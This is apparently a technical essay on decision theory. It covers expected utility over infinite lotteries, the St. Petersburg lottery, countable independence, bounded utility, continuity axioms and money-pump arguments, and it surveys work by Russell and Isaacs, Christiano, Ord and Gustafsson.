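A value for each basis member now determines a value for every lottery. We multiply each of the lottery's coordinates (the amounts of the basis members in it) by that member's value and add the results, which is always a finite sum. We give L the value 1 and every other basis member, including all the sure outcomes, the value 0. Ranking lotteries by the resulting function V is complete and transitive because V takes real values. V is also linear, so mixing A and B with the same C multiplies V(A) − V(B) by a positive weight, and independence holds. If V(A) > V(B) > V(C), a mixture of A and C is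 better than B when the weight on A is large enough and worse when it is small enough, so the Archimedean axiom holds.

The agent is indifferent among all finite lotteries but prefers the infinite lottery L to every one of them. It values L at 1, even though the expected value of L's prizes is 0.

For any utilities on outcomes and any real number v, the same method gives an agent that maximises expected utility over finite lotteries and values L at v. Two agents could therefore agree about every finite lottery and still disagree about whether L is better than x₁.

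Mennen's agent assigns value 0 to x₁ and value 1 to L, which is an even chance of x₁ or of the lottery that remains after the first tail. That remaining lottery must therefore have value 2. After a second tail the value is 4, after a third it is 8, and so on. At each toss, the agent's valuation is the correct average of what might happen next, so no finite number of applications of independence can show that anything is wrong. Yet the coin lands heads sooner or later with probability 1, and the agent then holds a prize worth 0.

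Mennen proposes an "extended von Neumann–Morgenstern hypothesis", under which a rational agent maximises expected utility over infinite lotteries as well as finite ones. The original axioms don't imply this, so it is an extra requirement.

### Countably many outcomes and no utility function

Without independence, we can use a Hamel basis to construct an agent whose preferences no real-valued utility represents. The following ordering does this with only countably many outcomes, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, whereas the long-ray ordering in the previous section needed an outcome for each countable ordinal.

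For each number r between 0 and 1, let Gᵣ be the lottery that yields xₙ with probability (1 − r)rⁿ⁻¹. These lotteries and the sure outcomes are linearly independent, because the sure outcomes in any finite combination affect only finitely many places on the list, and far enough along it, the term with the largest r exceeds all the others combined in size. So one Hamel basis can contain them all. We complete the basis with more lotteries, which is possible because every vector in this space is a combination of lotteries.

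There are uncountably many Gᵣ, so we can use each countable ordinal α ≥ 1 to label a different one, which we call Eα. The other members of the basis, including the sure outcomes, have no labels.

For each α, we need a path gα that starts at 0 on the long ray, moves continuously and strictly upwards, and reaches α at 1. The functions fα of the previous section map the segment from 0 to α onto the interval from 0 to 1, so the inverse of fα gives the path up to 1. Coordinates can be larger than 1, so for t above 1 we set gα(t) = α + (1 − 1/t), which stays below α + 1.

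We rank lotteries by a penalty, and smaller penalties are better. To find a lottery's penalty, we take the absolute value of each labelled coordinate and apply the path for its label. The penalty is the largest result, or 0 if the lottery has no labelled coordinates. There is always a largest result because only finitely many coordinates differ from zero.

All finite lotteries have penalty 0, so they tie for best. Eα has penalty α. A lottery with weight 2/3 on E₁ and 1/3 on E₂ has penalty 2/3, since g₁(2/3) = 2/3 and g₂(1/3) = 2/3. This mixture is better than both E₁ and E₂, so betweenness fails.

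The ordering satisfies axioms A1 to A5 from Garrabrant's *Concave Utility Question*. It is complete and transitive (A1 and A2) because the points on the ray are totally ordered.

- A3 requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C ties with B. Along the line from C to A, only finitely many coordinates are ever non-zero, and each changes continuously. The penalty therefore moves continuously along the ray and takes every value between those of C and A.
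- A4 requires that mixing B with a lottery at least as good never makes it worse. The absolute value of a mixture's coordinate is at most the weighted average of the absolute values for its parts. Its penalty is therefore no greater than the larger of theirs, which is B's.
- A5 requires that mixing B with a better lottery A makes it strictly better. Let b be B's penalty. For each label, either the path never reaches b or it reaches b at some coordinate t. In the second case, A's coordinate is smaller than t in absolute value and B's is at most t. Any positive weight on A therefore brings the mixture's coordinate below t, and its penalty below b.

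The penalty is continuous along lines, so the preferences also satisfy mixture continuity. But a real-valued utility would have to assign decreasing values to E₁, E₂, and so on through all the countable ordinals. This is impossible because it would again require uncountably many non-overlapping intervals on the real line.

This agent is indifferent among all finite lotteries, so giving them all the same number represents its preferences over them. But its preferences over infinite lotteries have no order representation. Cutting Eα off after enough outcomes gives finite lotteries as close to it as we like, and these all tie for best, while Eα does not. The agent's preferences are therefore discontinuous, as Debreu's theorem requires when no order representation exists.

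Both agents rank some infinite lottery outside the range of its own prizes. Mennen's agent thinks L is better than any of its prizes, and the agent with penalties thinks each Eα is worse than any of its prizes. This problem does not depend on the Hamel basis, because a much more familiar agent has it too.

### The St. Petersburg lottery

Suppose an agent's utility has no upper limit. For simplicity, suppose also that outcome y₀ has utility 0 and outcomes y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on have utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on. The St. Petersburg lottery S yields yₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Its expected utility would be 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which exceeds every real number.

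The original puzzle concerned money. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) recounts that few people would pay more than $20 to play a game with those payoffs in dollars. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that utility grows like the logarithm of money, which makes the expected utility finite. The 2024 paper also points out that bigger prizes bring the problem back. For instance, a prize of 2 to the power 2ⁿ dollars has a base-2 logarithm of 2ⁿ, so the expected utility is infinite again. Preventing this requires a bound on utility itself.

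Russell and Isaacs (*Infinite Prospects*, 2020) show that S is better than each of its outcomes without assigning S an expected utility. They cut the lottery off after n tosses, with y₀ as the prize if no head has appeared. This finite lottery has expected utility n. S gives the same prize if a head appears within n tosses and a better prize otherwise, so S is better by dominance. Since n can be as large as we like, S is better than every outcome. For example, the lottery cut off after 1,024 tosses is as good as y₁₀, which has utility 1,024, so S is better than y₁₀.

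They also argue that no possible outcome could be exactly as good as S. An outcome with finite utility is worse than S, by the argument just given. An outcome better than every yₙ, such as a prize of infinite utility, is better than S, because S always yields one of the yₙ. So adding more outcomes can't produce one equal to S, whether their utilities are real, hyperreal or surreal. By contrast, no existing coin is worth exactly as much as a one-in-six chance of a dollar, but such a coin could exist.

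### Countable independence

*Countable independence* applies to two mixtures with the same weights, one of lotteries A₁, A₂, A₃, … and the other of B₁, B₂, B₃, … If each Aₙ is at least as good as Bₙ, then the mixture of the Aₙ is at least as good as the mixture of the Bₙ, and it is strictly better if some Aₙ with positive weight is better than Bₙ. For mixtures of finitely many lotteries, this is ordinary independence.

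Russell motivates the extension with an example of Savage's. A businessman is considering whether to buy a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. This reasoning doesn't seem to depend on there being only two possible outcomes. He seems to have just as good a reason to buy if he would do so given each of countably many possible events, one of which must occur.

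Countable independence rules out a lottery S that is better than every one of its outcomes. S is a mixture of its outcomes y₁, y₂, y₃, ... with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... It is also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself with the same weights. If S were better than every yₙ, the mixture of copies would be better than the mixture of outcomes, so S would be better than itself. The same argument excludes Mennen's agent, and replacing "better" with "worse" in the argument excludes the agent with penalties.

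#### With the Archimedean axiom

Russell credits David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick (1954) and Peter Hammond (1998) with the result that, given the Archimedean axiom, countable independence is equivalent to maximising the expected value of a bounded real utility. A utility is bounded if all its values lie between two real numbers.

The theorems already covered can be used to prove that V, the linear representation given by independence and the Archimedean axiom, is bounded. Choose a lottery Z and set V(Z) = 0. If V had no upper bound, there would be lotteries A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on with V(Aₙ) at least 2ⁿ. Consider their mixture with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every Aₙ is better than Z, so replacing all the lotteries after the Nth with Z makes the mixture worse. The result is a finite mixture with a value of at least N. The original mixture would then have a value greater than every N,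 which is impossible because V is real-valued. A similar argument shows that V has a lower bound.

To see that V is expected utility, let A be an infinite lottery that yields xₙ with probability pₙ. Let qₙ be the probability that the outcome comes after xₙ, and let Rₙ be the lottery that remains in that case. By linearity,

V(A) = p₁V(x₁) + … + pₙV(xₙ) + qₙV(Rₙ).

As n increases, qₙ tends to zero. Since V(Rₙ) is bounded, the last term, qₙV(Rₙ), also tends to zero, so V(A) equals the expected utility of the outcomes. For Mennen's agent and the lottery L, qₙ is 1/2ⁿ but V(Rₙ) is 2ⁿ, so the last term is 1 for every n.

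Conversely, if utility is bounded, every lottery has an expected utility, and the expected utility of a countable mixture is the weighted sum of the expected utilities of its parts. This implies countable independence. So someone who thinks real numbers are enough has a principled way to extend expected utility to infinite lotteries, provided they accept bounded utility.

#### What happens to agents that violate it

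Russell and Isaacs argue that an agent that violates countable independence will make choices it could have known would leave it worse off. Their example is Lin, whose utility is linear in dollars. She has a ticket for a St. Petersburg game, which pays $2ⁿ if a coin first lands heads on toss n. A stranger offers to swap it for $100 and a ticket for the same game with a different coin, but collecting them requires a journey that costs $50. The tickets are alike, so she sets off to gain $50.

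On the stranger's doorstep, Lin learns that the other coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so the new ticket is worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, including $116, so she keeps it and goes home, having spent $50 for nothing. She would have refused the trade whatever the result, because every result is finite. Staying home was certain to be better than going and refusing to trade.

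Lin might foresee this and stay at home, but suppose the stranger will visit her, tell her how her own ticket turned out, and then offer the other ticket in return for hers and $100. She knows she would accept whatever she heard, because her own ticket would by then be worth only a finite sum. Beforehand, she thinks the trade is bad, so she would pay $50 to prevent the visit, even though letting the stranger in and refusing to trade would cost her nothing.

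Put another way, Lin can predict that she will regret her plan whatever she learns, and she is willing to pay to avoid information. If a friend with the same preferences learned how the stranger's coin had landed and could only advise her, Lin would want to ignore the advice.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne responded to arguments of this kind by saying that rationality doesn't always forbid dominated choices when infinity is involved. They pointed to cases with infinitely many available strategies, each worse than some other. It is hard to blame someone for choosing a dominated strategy when every strategy is dominated. But Lin has only a few strategies, and staying at home is not dominated.

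They also compared a person at two times to two players in a game, who can each act rationally and still do badly together. Russell and Isaacs answer that this comparison would equally undermine the usual arguments for independence in finite cases. That seems right, but it means their case depends on accepting those arguments. Someone who accepts independence because violating it leads to bad sequences of choices has nearly the same reason to accept the countable version. Someone like Garrabrant, who would stick to an agreed policy instead of choosing again after each piece of news, can reject both.

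### Countable independence without the Archimedean axiom

Bounded utilities need not be real numbers. An agent that ranks lotteries first by its chance of survival and then by its chance of a dollar satisfies countable independence, even though no real-valued utility represents its preferences. Both criteria are probabilities, so each is bounded.

Russell proves more generally that a complete and transitive ordering of infinite lotteries satisfies countable independence exactly when we can give each outcome a sequence of numbers between −1 and 1, with one entry for each ordinal before some fixed ordinal, and rank lotteries by the first entry at which their expected sequences differ. The sequences may be infinitely long, and may continue past every finite position to position ω and beyond.

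Such rankings satisfy countable independence. Suppose that each Aₙ is at least as good as Bₙ, and that at least one pair with positive weight differs. Because the positions are well-ordered, there is a first position at which any of these pairs differ. At that position, every Aₙ has at least as high an expected value as Bₙ, and at least one has a higher value. The mixture of the Aₙ therefore has a higher expected value there than the mixture of the Bₙ, and the same expected value at every earlier position.

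The proof of the other direction is longer. Like the proof of the Hausner–Wendel theorem, it uses the gains A − B from exchanging one lottery for another. (Russell works in a slightly larger space, but gains are enough to explain the idea.) Let the size of a gain be the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

First, countable independence ensures that a countable mixture of favourable gains, each of size at most 1, is itself favourable. It follows that there is no infinite sequence of favourable gains v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, all of size at most 1, in which each is worth at least twice the one before. Suppose there were, and let w be their mixture with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In this mixture, each of the 2ⁿ terms that come after vₙ is worth at least vₙ/2ⁿ. Together they are worth at least vₙ, and the other terms are favourable, so w is worth more than vₙ. This holds for every n,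 so all the gains w − vₙ are favourable. But their mixture with the same weights is w − w, which is no gain at all. (Halving the gains w − vₙ keeps their sizes within the limit.)

So some gain e is at least as good as every gain of size at most 1. Otherwise, we could start with any favourable gain, find one worth more than twice as much, and repeat, which would produce the forbidden sequence.

We can now measure every gain against e. The first number for a gain v is the cut-off t such that v is worth more than any smaller multiple of e and less than any larger one. If v has size at most 1, t is between −1 and 1. Gains whose first number is 0 are either negligible compared with e or worth nothing. The same argument gives these gains their own ceiling, which we use to define the second number, and so on. The Hahn–Banach theorem from functional analysis lets us extend each new measure to all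 gains without exceeding the limits. After infinitely many stages, we continue with the gains that got 0 at every earlier stage. Each stage leaves fewer gains to measure, so the process ends at some ordinal.

#### Hierarchies with a top but no bottom

The theorem allows one type of good to be infinitely better than another, but it rules out an endless upward hierarchy, such as the earlier prizes g₁, g₂, g₃, …, each infinitely better than the one before. An infinite lottery that gives every prize a positive probability is better than each of these prizes, because even its chance of gₙ₊₁, with nothing otherwise, is better than gₙ for certain. Countable independence therefore fails, whatever the exact probabilities.

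It is acceptable for an agent to care about today's happiness above all, then about tomorrow's, and so on forever. Russell and Isaacs note that the reverse order, with each day mattering infinitely more than the one before, is not possible. They find this asymmetry surprising and don't try to defend it by intuition.

Their Limitedness condition is equivalent to countable independence, given ordinary independence, and is easier to apply. Relative to a baseline lottery Z, lottery B is at least twice as good as lottery A if an even chance of B or Z is at least as good as A. Limitedness rules out any infinite sequence of lotteries that starts above the baseline and at least doubles in this sense at every step, and any that gets worse in the same way.

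Limitedness has to be checked for lotteries as well as for outcomes. In an example they give, outcomes have scores (x, 1/x), with x above 0 and at most 1, and the agent uses the expected second score only to break ties on the expected first score. No two outcomes tie on x, so the second score never decides between them. But mixtures of the outcomes (1/2ⁿ, 2ⁿ) and (1, 1) can be weighted so that the expected first score is always 1/2. As n goes from 1 to 5, the expected second score is 2, 3, 5, 9 and 17, and it grows without limit. These lotteries violate Limitedness, although no sequence of outcomes does.

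### Keeping utility unbounded

Many people would rather give up countable independence than accept bounded utility. Russell and Isaacs take seriously an objection to bounded utility from the philosopher Vann McGee. If a Snickers bar today always adds the same amount of utility, and total utility is bounded, then a thousand years of happiness starting far enough in the future must be worth less than the bar. If infinitely many such periods each added more than the bar, total utility would exceed any bound.

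Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's example of Methuselah doesn't assume that utilities add up in this way. For every positive probability p, there is some number of years such that Methuselah prefers a chance p of living that much longer to a dollar for certain. No bounded utility fits these preferences, since a small enough chance of even the maximum is worth less than a dollar. Lexicographic utilities don't help either, unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar. Russell and Isaacs think his preferences seem fine, but aren't sure what to conclude.

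#### Contradictions without a utility function

Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), a post on LessWrong, shows that giving up numerical utilities, completeness or transitivity isn't enough to keep Methuselah's preferences. It assumes only that no lottery is both better and worse than another, and that a mixture becomes better if we replace every part with something better.

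Suppose each outcome in an infinite list z₀, z₁, z₂, … is worse than an even chance of z₀ or the next outcome on the list. A lottery yields z₀ with probability 1/2, z₁ with probability 1/4, z₂ with probability 1/8 and so on. Replacing each zₙ with an even chance of z₀ or zₙ₊₁ is an improvement in every case. After the replacements, the probability of z₀ is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, or 1/2. The probability of z₁ is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the other probabilities are also unchanged. The improved lottery is therefore the same as the original, which means that the original lottery is better than itself.

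If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, an even weaker principle fails, namely that a mixture of lotteries that are all better than some outcome is better than that outcome, and similarly for worse. Suppose a neutral outcome has utility 0, and a lottery has prizes with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27 and probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and so on. The prizes contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on to the expected utility. If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair is worse than the neutral outcome. If we leave the first prize on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, the first prize and every pair are better than the neutral outcome. The principle therefore implies that the lottery is both better and worse than the neutral outcome.

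One respondent compared this to rearranging a divergent series, which can give any answer. But the proof describes one lottery as a mixture in two ways, each with probabilities that sum to 1, and never sums an infinite series of utilities. The analogy is still apt in one respect, since someone who rejects the principle will say we can't judge the whole lottery by judging its groups.

Christiano also gives a version about ties. Suppose the utilities are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities. If we pair the prizes from the beginning, every pair ties with the neutral outcome, so the whole lottery seems to tie with it too. But if we set aside the first prize and pair the rest, those pairs also tie with the neutral outcome, so the lottery amounts to an even chance of a good prize or the neutral outcome, which is better than neutral.

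Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Preference for Equivalent Random Variables* (2009) raises a different problem for unbounded utility. If the values of payoffs add up, an agent can't rank the payoffs by their probabilities alone, as W, X and Y illustrated earlier. Russell and Isaacs report that Meacham uses this argument against completeness instead. The argument doesn't affect Russell and Isaacs's own view, because countable independence already excludes the unbounded utilities it depends on.

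#### Restricting the lotteries

Several respondents to Christiano would keep unbounded utility and restrict the lotteries. One proposal admits only lotteries whose expected absolute utility is finite. Any mixture of two admitted lotteries is also admitted, and so is the lottery that results from learning that some event of positive probability has occurred. Expected utility is then a real number for every admitted lottery, and all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold. Even countable independence holds whenever both mixtures are admitted. The proposal excludes the St. Petersburg lottery, although it is a countable mixture of admitted outcomes.

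The restriction works mathematically, but it protects an agent only if the agent's beliefs satisfy it, and an agent may come to face a lottery that the theory excludes. Christiano thinks we already face such lotteries, because quantities such as the number of happy people in the universe have no finite expected value given our uncertainty. One respondent suggested that sound reasoning might assign enormous prizes correspondingly small probabilities, but was unsure how to justify this.

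A stricter version admits only finite lotteries. Christiano doubts that unbounded utility would then mean much. Even if each of an agent's decisions involved finitely many outcomes, the agent might face infinitely many decisions. Its parents' choices about how to raise it would affect all of them, and so would involve infinitely many outcomes. He concludes that anyone committed to unbounded utility should consider giving up preferences over lotteries altogether, though he later became more sympathetic to giving up his dominance principle.

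#### Weakening dominance

We could also admit every lottery but apply countable independence only to lotteries that are not better than all of their possible outcomes, since a principle devised for finite cases may need an exception for infinite ones. This removes the contradiction, but Lin will still make her wasted journey.

Another respondent preferred to rely on stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The condition depends only on the final probabilities, so it can never rank a lottery above itself. But it leaves many comparisons open. For example, neither $5 for certain nor an even chance of $11 or nothing dominates the other, so the agent needs another rule for ordinary choices.

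In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) offers a rule that gives infinite lotteries infinite expected utilities. He considers bounding utility to have a serious drawback, because it changes how an agent ranks finite lotteries in order to solve a technical problem about infinite ones.

Ord represents hyperreal numbers by sequences of real numbers. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions, and a fixed rule called an ultrafilter determines which sets are large. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that he calls ω. The value of an infinite sum is the number that its sequence of partial sums represents, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … is ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. If we add up the expected utility of S toss by toss, we get ω. A half chance of S, with y₀ otherwise, has expected utility ω/2, so the agent can prefer S to a half chance of it. Chen and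 Rubio's surreal theory lacked a definition of infinite sums that could do this.

The new sums differ slightly from the usual ones. For example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … comes to 1 − 1/2^ω, which is infinitesimally less than 1. Without a correction, a prize of utility 1 that the agent receives no matter which toss gives the first head would be worth slightly less than the same prize for certain. Ord allows rounding where these differences are unwanted.

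Countable independence still fails with hyperreal expectations, because ω is greater than the utility of every prize in S. Hyperreal expectations also leave some comparisons unsettled. If a lottery has utilities 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the partial sums of its expected utility are 0.5, −0.25, 0.875, −0.8125 and so on, alternating between positive and negative. Whether the total is above 0 depends on whether the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions or the set of even ones. Ord treats a claim as indeterminate if different ultrafilters give different answers. On that approach, an agent has no determinate preference between this lottery and the neutral outcome, so the agent's preference ordering is incomplete.

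## Which axioms exclude which orderings, and whether rationality requires them

Four of the orderings described so far have no expected-utility representation, and they violate different axioms. The survival agent first maximises its chance of survival, and then its chance of a dollar. Mennen's agent values the coin-tossing lottery L at 1 and every finite lottery at 0. The long-ray ordering has one outcome for each countable ordinal, while the penalty ordering uses a Hamel basis and needs only countably many outcomes.

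In the table, "continuity in distance" is continuity in the distance used earlier, the sum of the absolute differences between two lotteries' probabilities.

| Ordering | Independence | Betweenness | Mixture continuity | Continuity in distance | Countably bounded | Countable independence | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival agent (lexicographic) | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | none |
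| Mennen's agent | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | order and linear |
| Long-ray ordering | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | none |
| Penalty ordering (Hamel basis) | no | no | yes | no | no | no | none |

A column for the Archimedean axiom would match the one for mixture continuity. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) proves that the two axioms are equivalent for complete and transitive orderings that satisfy a convexity condition. I therefore use "continuity" below for both, unless the difference matters.

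### What excludes each ordering

Mixture continuity excludes the survival agent, whose rankings jump when the risk of death reaches zero.

Mennen's agent satisfies mixture continuity, because a linear function is continuous along a line, but continuity in distance excludes it. If we stop L after 20 tosses and award x₁ when no head has appeared, we get a finite lottery less than two millionths away from L. The agent ranks this lottery, and every version with more tosses, equal to x₁, but it ranks L above them all. Countable independence also excludes this agent, since the axiom would imply that L is better than itself.

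The long-ray ordering is continuous in both senses, but independence excludes it, as the procedure for measuring utility shows. Outcome 1 ranks between outcome 0 and every outcome x from 2 up. Given independence and mixture continuity, there is exactly one probability p(x) such that a lottery giving x with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise ties with outcome 1. If y is better than x, the same chance of y is better than outcome 1, so p(y) must be smaller than p(x). The numbers p(x) would therefore fall strictly as x runs through the countable ordinals. That is impossible, because the drops would form uncountably many non-overlapping intervals, and the real line can contain only countably many. In the long-ray ordering, p(x) is instead 1/2 for every x from 2 up, which violates independence.

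Requiring both a best and a worst outcome would also exclude the ordering. It already has a worst outcome, 0, so suppose we add an outcome T that is better than all the others. By betweenness, mixtures of T and 0 improve as the chance of T rises, and by mixture continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as one of these mixtures. The chances of T in the matching mixtures would then have to increase strictly through all the countable ordinals, which is impossible for the same reason.

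Betweenness excludes the penalty ordering, since a mixture of E₁ and E₂ can be better than both, and so does continuity in distance.

Independence and continuity in distance together exclude all four orderings, along with every other ordering that bounded expected utility can't represent. Mixing changes probabilities gradually, so continuity in distance implies mixture continuity. Mixture continuity and independence together yield a linear representation V. Suppose V has no upper bound. Fix a lottery Z and, for each n, choose a lottery Aₙ with V(Aₙ) at least V(Z) + n. The mixture that gives Aₙ a weight of 1/n and Z the rest approaches Z as n grows, yet its value is always at least V(Z) + 1. A lottery with value V(Z) + 1/2 would be better than Z but worse than all these mixtures, which contradicts continuity. The same argument gives a lower bound, and a linear representation with both bounds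 is an expected-utility representation, as the previous section showed.

### How one tie can imply continuity

Continuity axioms are about limits, so they are hard to assess by introspection. Bauch (2025), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, replaces them with a condition about ties. With n + 1 outcomes, the lotteries form an n-dimensional shape. The condition is that some n lotteries all tie with one another and span a hyperplane, a flat surface of n − 1 dimensions. A complete and transitive ordering that satisfies independence meets this condition exactly when it is continuous in distance, and exactly when it has an expected-utility representation.

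With three outcomes, the lotteries form a triangle and a hyperplane is a line, so a single tie between two distinct lotteries is enough to rule out jumps in the ordering. Suppose P and P′ tie, and Q and Q′ are any two lotteries that differ by the same changes in probability as P and P′. Then an even mixture of P and Q′ is the same lottery as an even mixture of P′ and Q. Since P and P′ tie, independence implies that this mixture also ties with an even mixture of P and Q. By independence again, Q′ ties with Q. All lotteries on any line parallel to the one through P and P′ therefore tie with each other. Unless every lottery in the triangle ties, those on one side of each line are better than those on the line and those on the other side are worse, so the ordering has no jumps.

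The survival agent has no such tie, because two lotteries tie only if they give the same probabilities of survival and of the dollar, which makes them identical. If the agent were indifferent between certain life and a lottery that gives life plus a dollar with probability 999,999 in a million and death otherwise, independence would commit it to the same exchange rate between survival and dollars across all lotteries.

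Bauch's condition requires more ties when there are more outcomes. With four outcomes, it requires three tied lotteries that do not lie on one line. Suppose the fourth outcome is life plus a sandwich, and the agent values the sandwich at half a dollar. The sandwich then ties with an even chance of the dollar, but the agent still gives survival absolute priority. Tied lotteries must therefore have the same chance of survival and the same expected value of the extras, so they always lie on one line.

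Both assumptions are necessary for the theorem. Bauch describes an ordering that is lexicographic except that all lotteries giving the top-priority outcome a probability of exactly 1/2 are tied. This ordering has enough ties and satisfies betweenness, but it violates independence and is not continuous. The restriction to finitely many outcomes is also necessary. Mennen's agent satisfies independence and is indifferent among all finite lotteries, yet its preferences are discontinuous in distance.

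Bauch presents the condition as a willingness to make trade-offs. This is more concrete than requiring a set of probabilities to be closed, but it won't persuade someone who thinks we should never trade off survival against dollars.

### From small risks to large ones

The usual defence of continuity is that people do risk death for small gains, and that an agent who refused every such trade would hardly ever use its second criterion. But a preference isn't irrational just because it rarely affects a choice.

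A better argument builds large risks out of small ones. According to *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), Larry Temkin argued that an agent who accepts "continuity for easy cases", where a chance of a small improvement compensates for a risk of a small loss, must also accept it for extreme cases. The paper finds a flaw in Temkin's argument but shows that a better proof is possible.

With independence, one version of the proof is short. Take a sequence of outcomes in which each is slightly worse than the one before:

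- O₀ is 40 more years of life and an extra dollar.
- O₁ is 40 more years without the dollar.
- Each later outcome has one day less, down to immediate death.

Suppose that, at every point in the sequence, the agent would exchange an outcome for a gamble that moves it one place up with probability 0.999 and one place down with probability 0.001. It then accepts a 0.001 chance of O₂, with O₀ otherwise, in place of O₁. It also accepts a gamble between O₁ and O₃ in place of O₂. By independence, replacing O₂ in the first gamble with this second gamble doesn't make the first gamble worse, and replacing O₁ with O₀ then improves it. So the agent accepts a one in a million chance of O₃, with O₀ otherwise, in place of O₁. Each further step multiplies the risk by 0.001 and adds a day to the possible loss. Forty years contain 14,610 days, so for a dollar the agent accepts a 1 in 10⁴³⁸³⁰ risk of immediate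 death.

This risk is positive, which is all that continuity requires. An agent who accepts transitivity and independence can avoid the conclusion only by refusing an easy trade somewhere in the sequence. The agent might hold, for instance, that someone with one day to live should never risk that day for a second one, however good the odds. Giving survival absolute priority looks much less attractive when death is the end of a series of slightly shorter lives.

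Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, reaches a similar result for anyone who aims, under certainty, to maximise a continuous value such as lifetime income. Given transitivity and a weak trade-off principle, they can't combine continuity for easy cases with the common intuition against full continuity. Stefánsson then explores a still weaker continuity condition compatible with that intuition.

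The argument applies only when a series of small steps connects the two goods being compared. It challenges someone who gives absolute priority to staying alive, since lives come in all lengths, but not someone who thinks salvation is infinitely better than any earthly good, unless such a series connects those too.

### Whether money pumps reach continuity

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses money pumps to argue for all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

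The argument applies most directly to independence. Garrabrant's couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but prefer Atlanta as the fallback while Bob may still get the job in California. Suppose Atlanta is their current fallback, and someone offers to make it binding for a penny. If they decline and Bob doesn't get the job, the same person will offer to swap Atlanta for Boston, and they will accept. Declining the first offer therefore amounts to choosing Boston as the fallback, which they like less, so they pay the penny. If they had declined both offers, they would have kept Atlanta as the fallback for free. Gustafsson rejects the reply that they would stick to their plan and refuse the swap, because he thinks it irrational to follow a plan against one's own preference at the moment of choice.

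No finite series of offers can lead the survival agent to a sure loss if the agent knows all the offers and probabilities in advance and correctly predicts its later choices. Because its preferences are complete, transitive and independent, choosing the best option at each later stage also gives it the best plan overall. It could decline every offer, so it never follows a plan that it ranks below doing so. The same reasoning applies to any agent that violates only continuity. Gustafsson gives the example of stochastic leximin, an ordering with absolute priority for avoiding the worst outcomes, which violates continuity but cannot be led to a sure loss.

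For continuity he therefore relies on something close to a money pump. Applied to the survival agent, the argument goes as follows:

1. The agent prefers life plus a dollar to life plus 50 cents, and prefers life plus 50 cents to life alone.
2. It prefers life alone to any gamble between life plus a dollar and death, however small the risk of death.
3. By transitivity, it prefers life plus 50 cents to any such gamble.
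4. Suppose it holds a gamble of this kind. It will pay 50 cents to replace the gamble with life plus a dollar for certain.
5. The payment stays at 50 cents as the risk of death approaches zero, so an exploiter can collect it while giving almost nothing in return.

Continuity also fails when an agent prefers any chance of a wonderful prize, however slim, to some ordinary good. An agent who values immortality this way will pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of it.

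Both agents violate Gustafsson's Principle of Limit Unexploitability, which forbids paying a fixed amount when one is arbitrarily likely to end up with just a worse version of what one had. Gustafsson finds this principle compelling, but grants that it may be less plausible than the principle against ordinary money pumps.

In an ordinary money pump, the victim gets nothing for its money and ends up worse off by its own standards. The survival agent pays 50 cents to remove a risk of death, which by its own standards is worth more than that. Calling the purchase exploitation assumes that removing a small enough risk of death is worth less than 50 cents, which the agent denies.

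Gustafsson considers the reply that the agent's preference for life over death might be infinitely strong. He says that such an agent should pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small reduction in the risk of death, which seems fanatical. But he allows that infinite differences in preference may justify this behaviour, so he finds the argument compelling only for agents who have no rationally permitted infinite differences. This leaves open the original question of whether rationality permits such differences.

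Offers that approach a limit also raise a practical problem, because they require arbitrarily small probabilities. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that these need not be available, since someone has to produce them physically and no one can toss enough coins to reach every small probability. An agent who values life at 10⁴⁰ dollars satisfies the Archimedean axiom and will still pay 50 cents to remove a one in 10³⁰ risk of death. If the smallest probability an exploiter can produce is about one in 10³⁰, this agent pays whenever the survival agent does, so the exploiter gains nothing from the survival agent's violation of continuity.

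The argument also fails with an infinite series of offers. Gustafsson imagines an exploiter who offers an agent an endless series of trades. The exploiter gives the agent more and more money for accepting each one, but takes it all back, plus an extra payment, if the agent accepts every trade. Anyone who likes money seems to have a reason to accept each trade, and that doesn't show that their preferences are irrational. He argues that rationality can't require the agent to accept them all, since an agent who foresaw doing so would decline the first.

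### Continuity as a convenience

The arguments for independence don't also establish continuity. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, recalls that axioms about consistent behaviour in decision trees imply a preference ordering that satisfies independence, but he assumes continuity separately. Russell thinks there are strong normative arguments for countable independence but not for the Archimedean axiom, which may be only "a technically convenient simplification". He cites Luce and Raiffa's game theory textbook and Alan Hájek and Harris Nover for this view.

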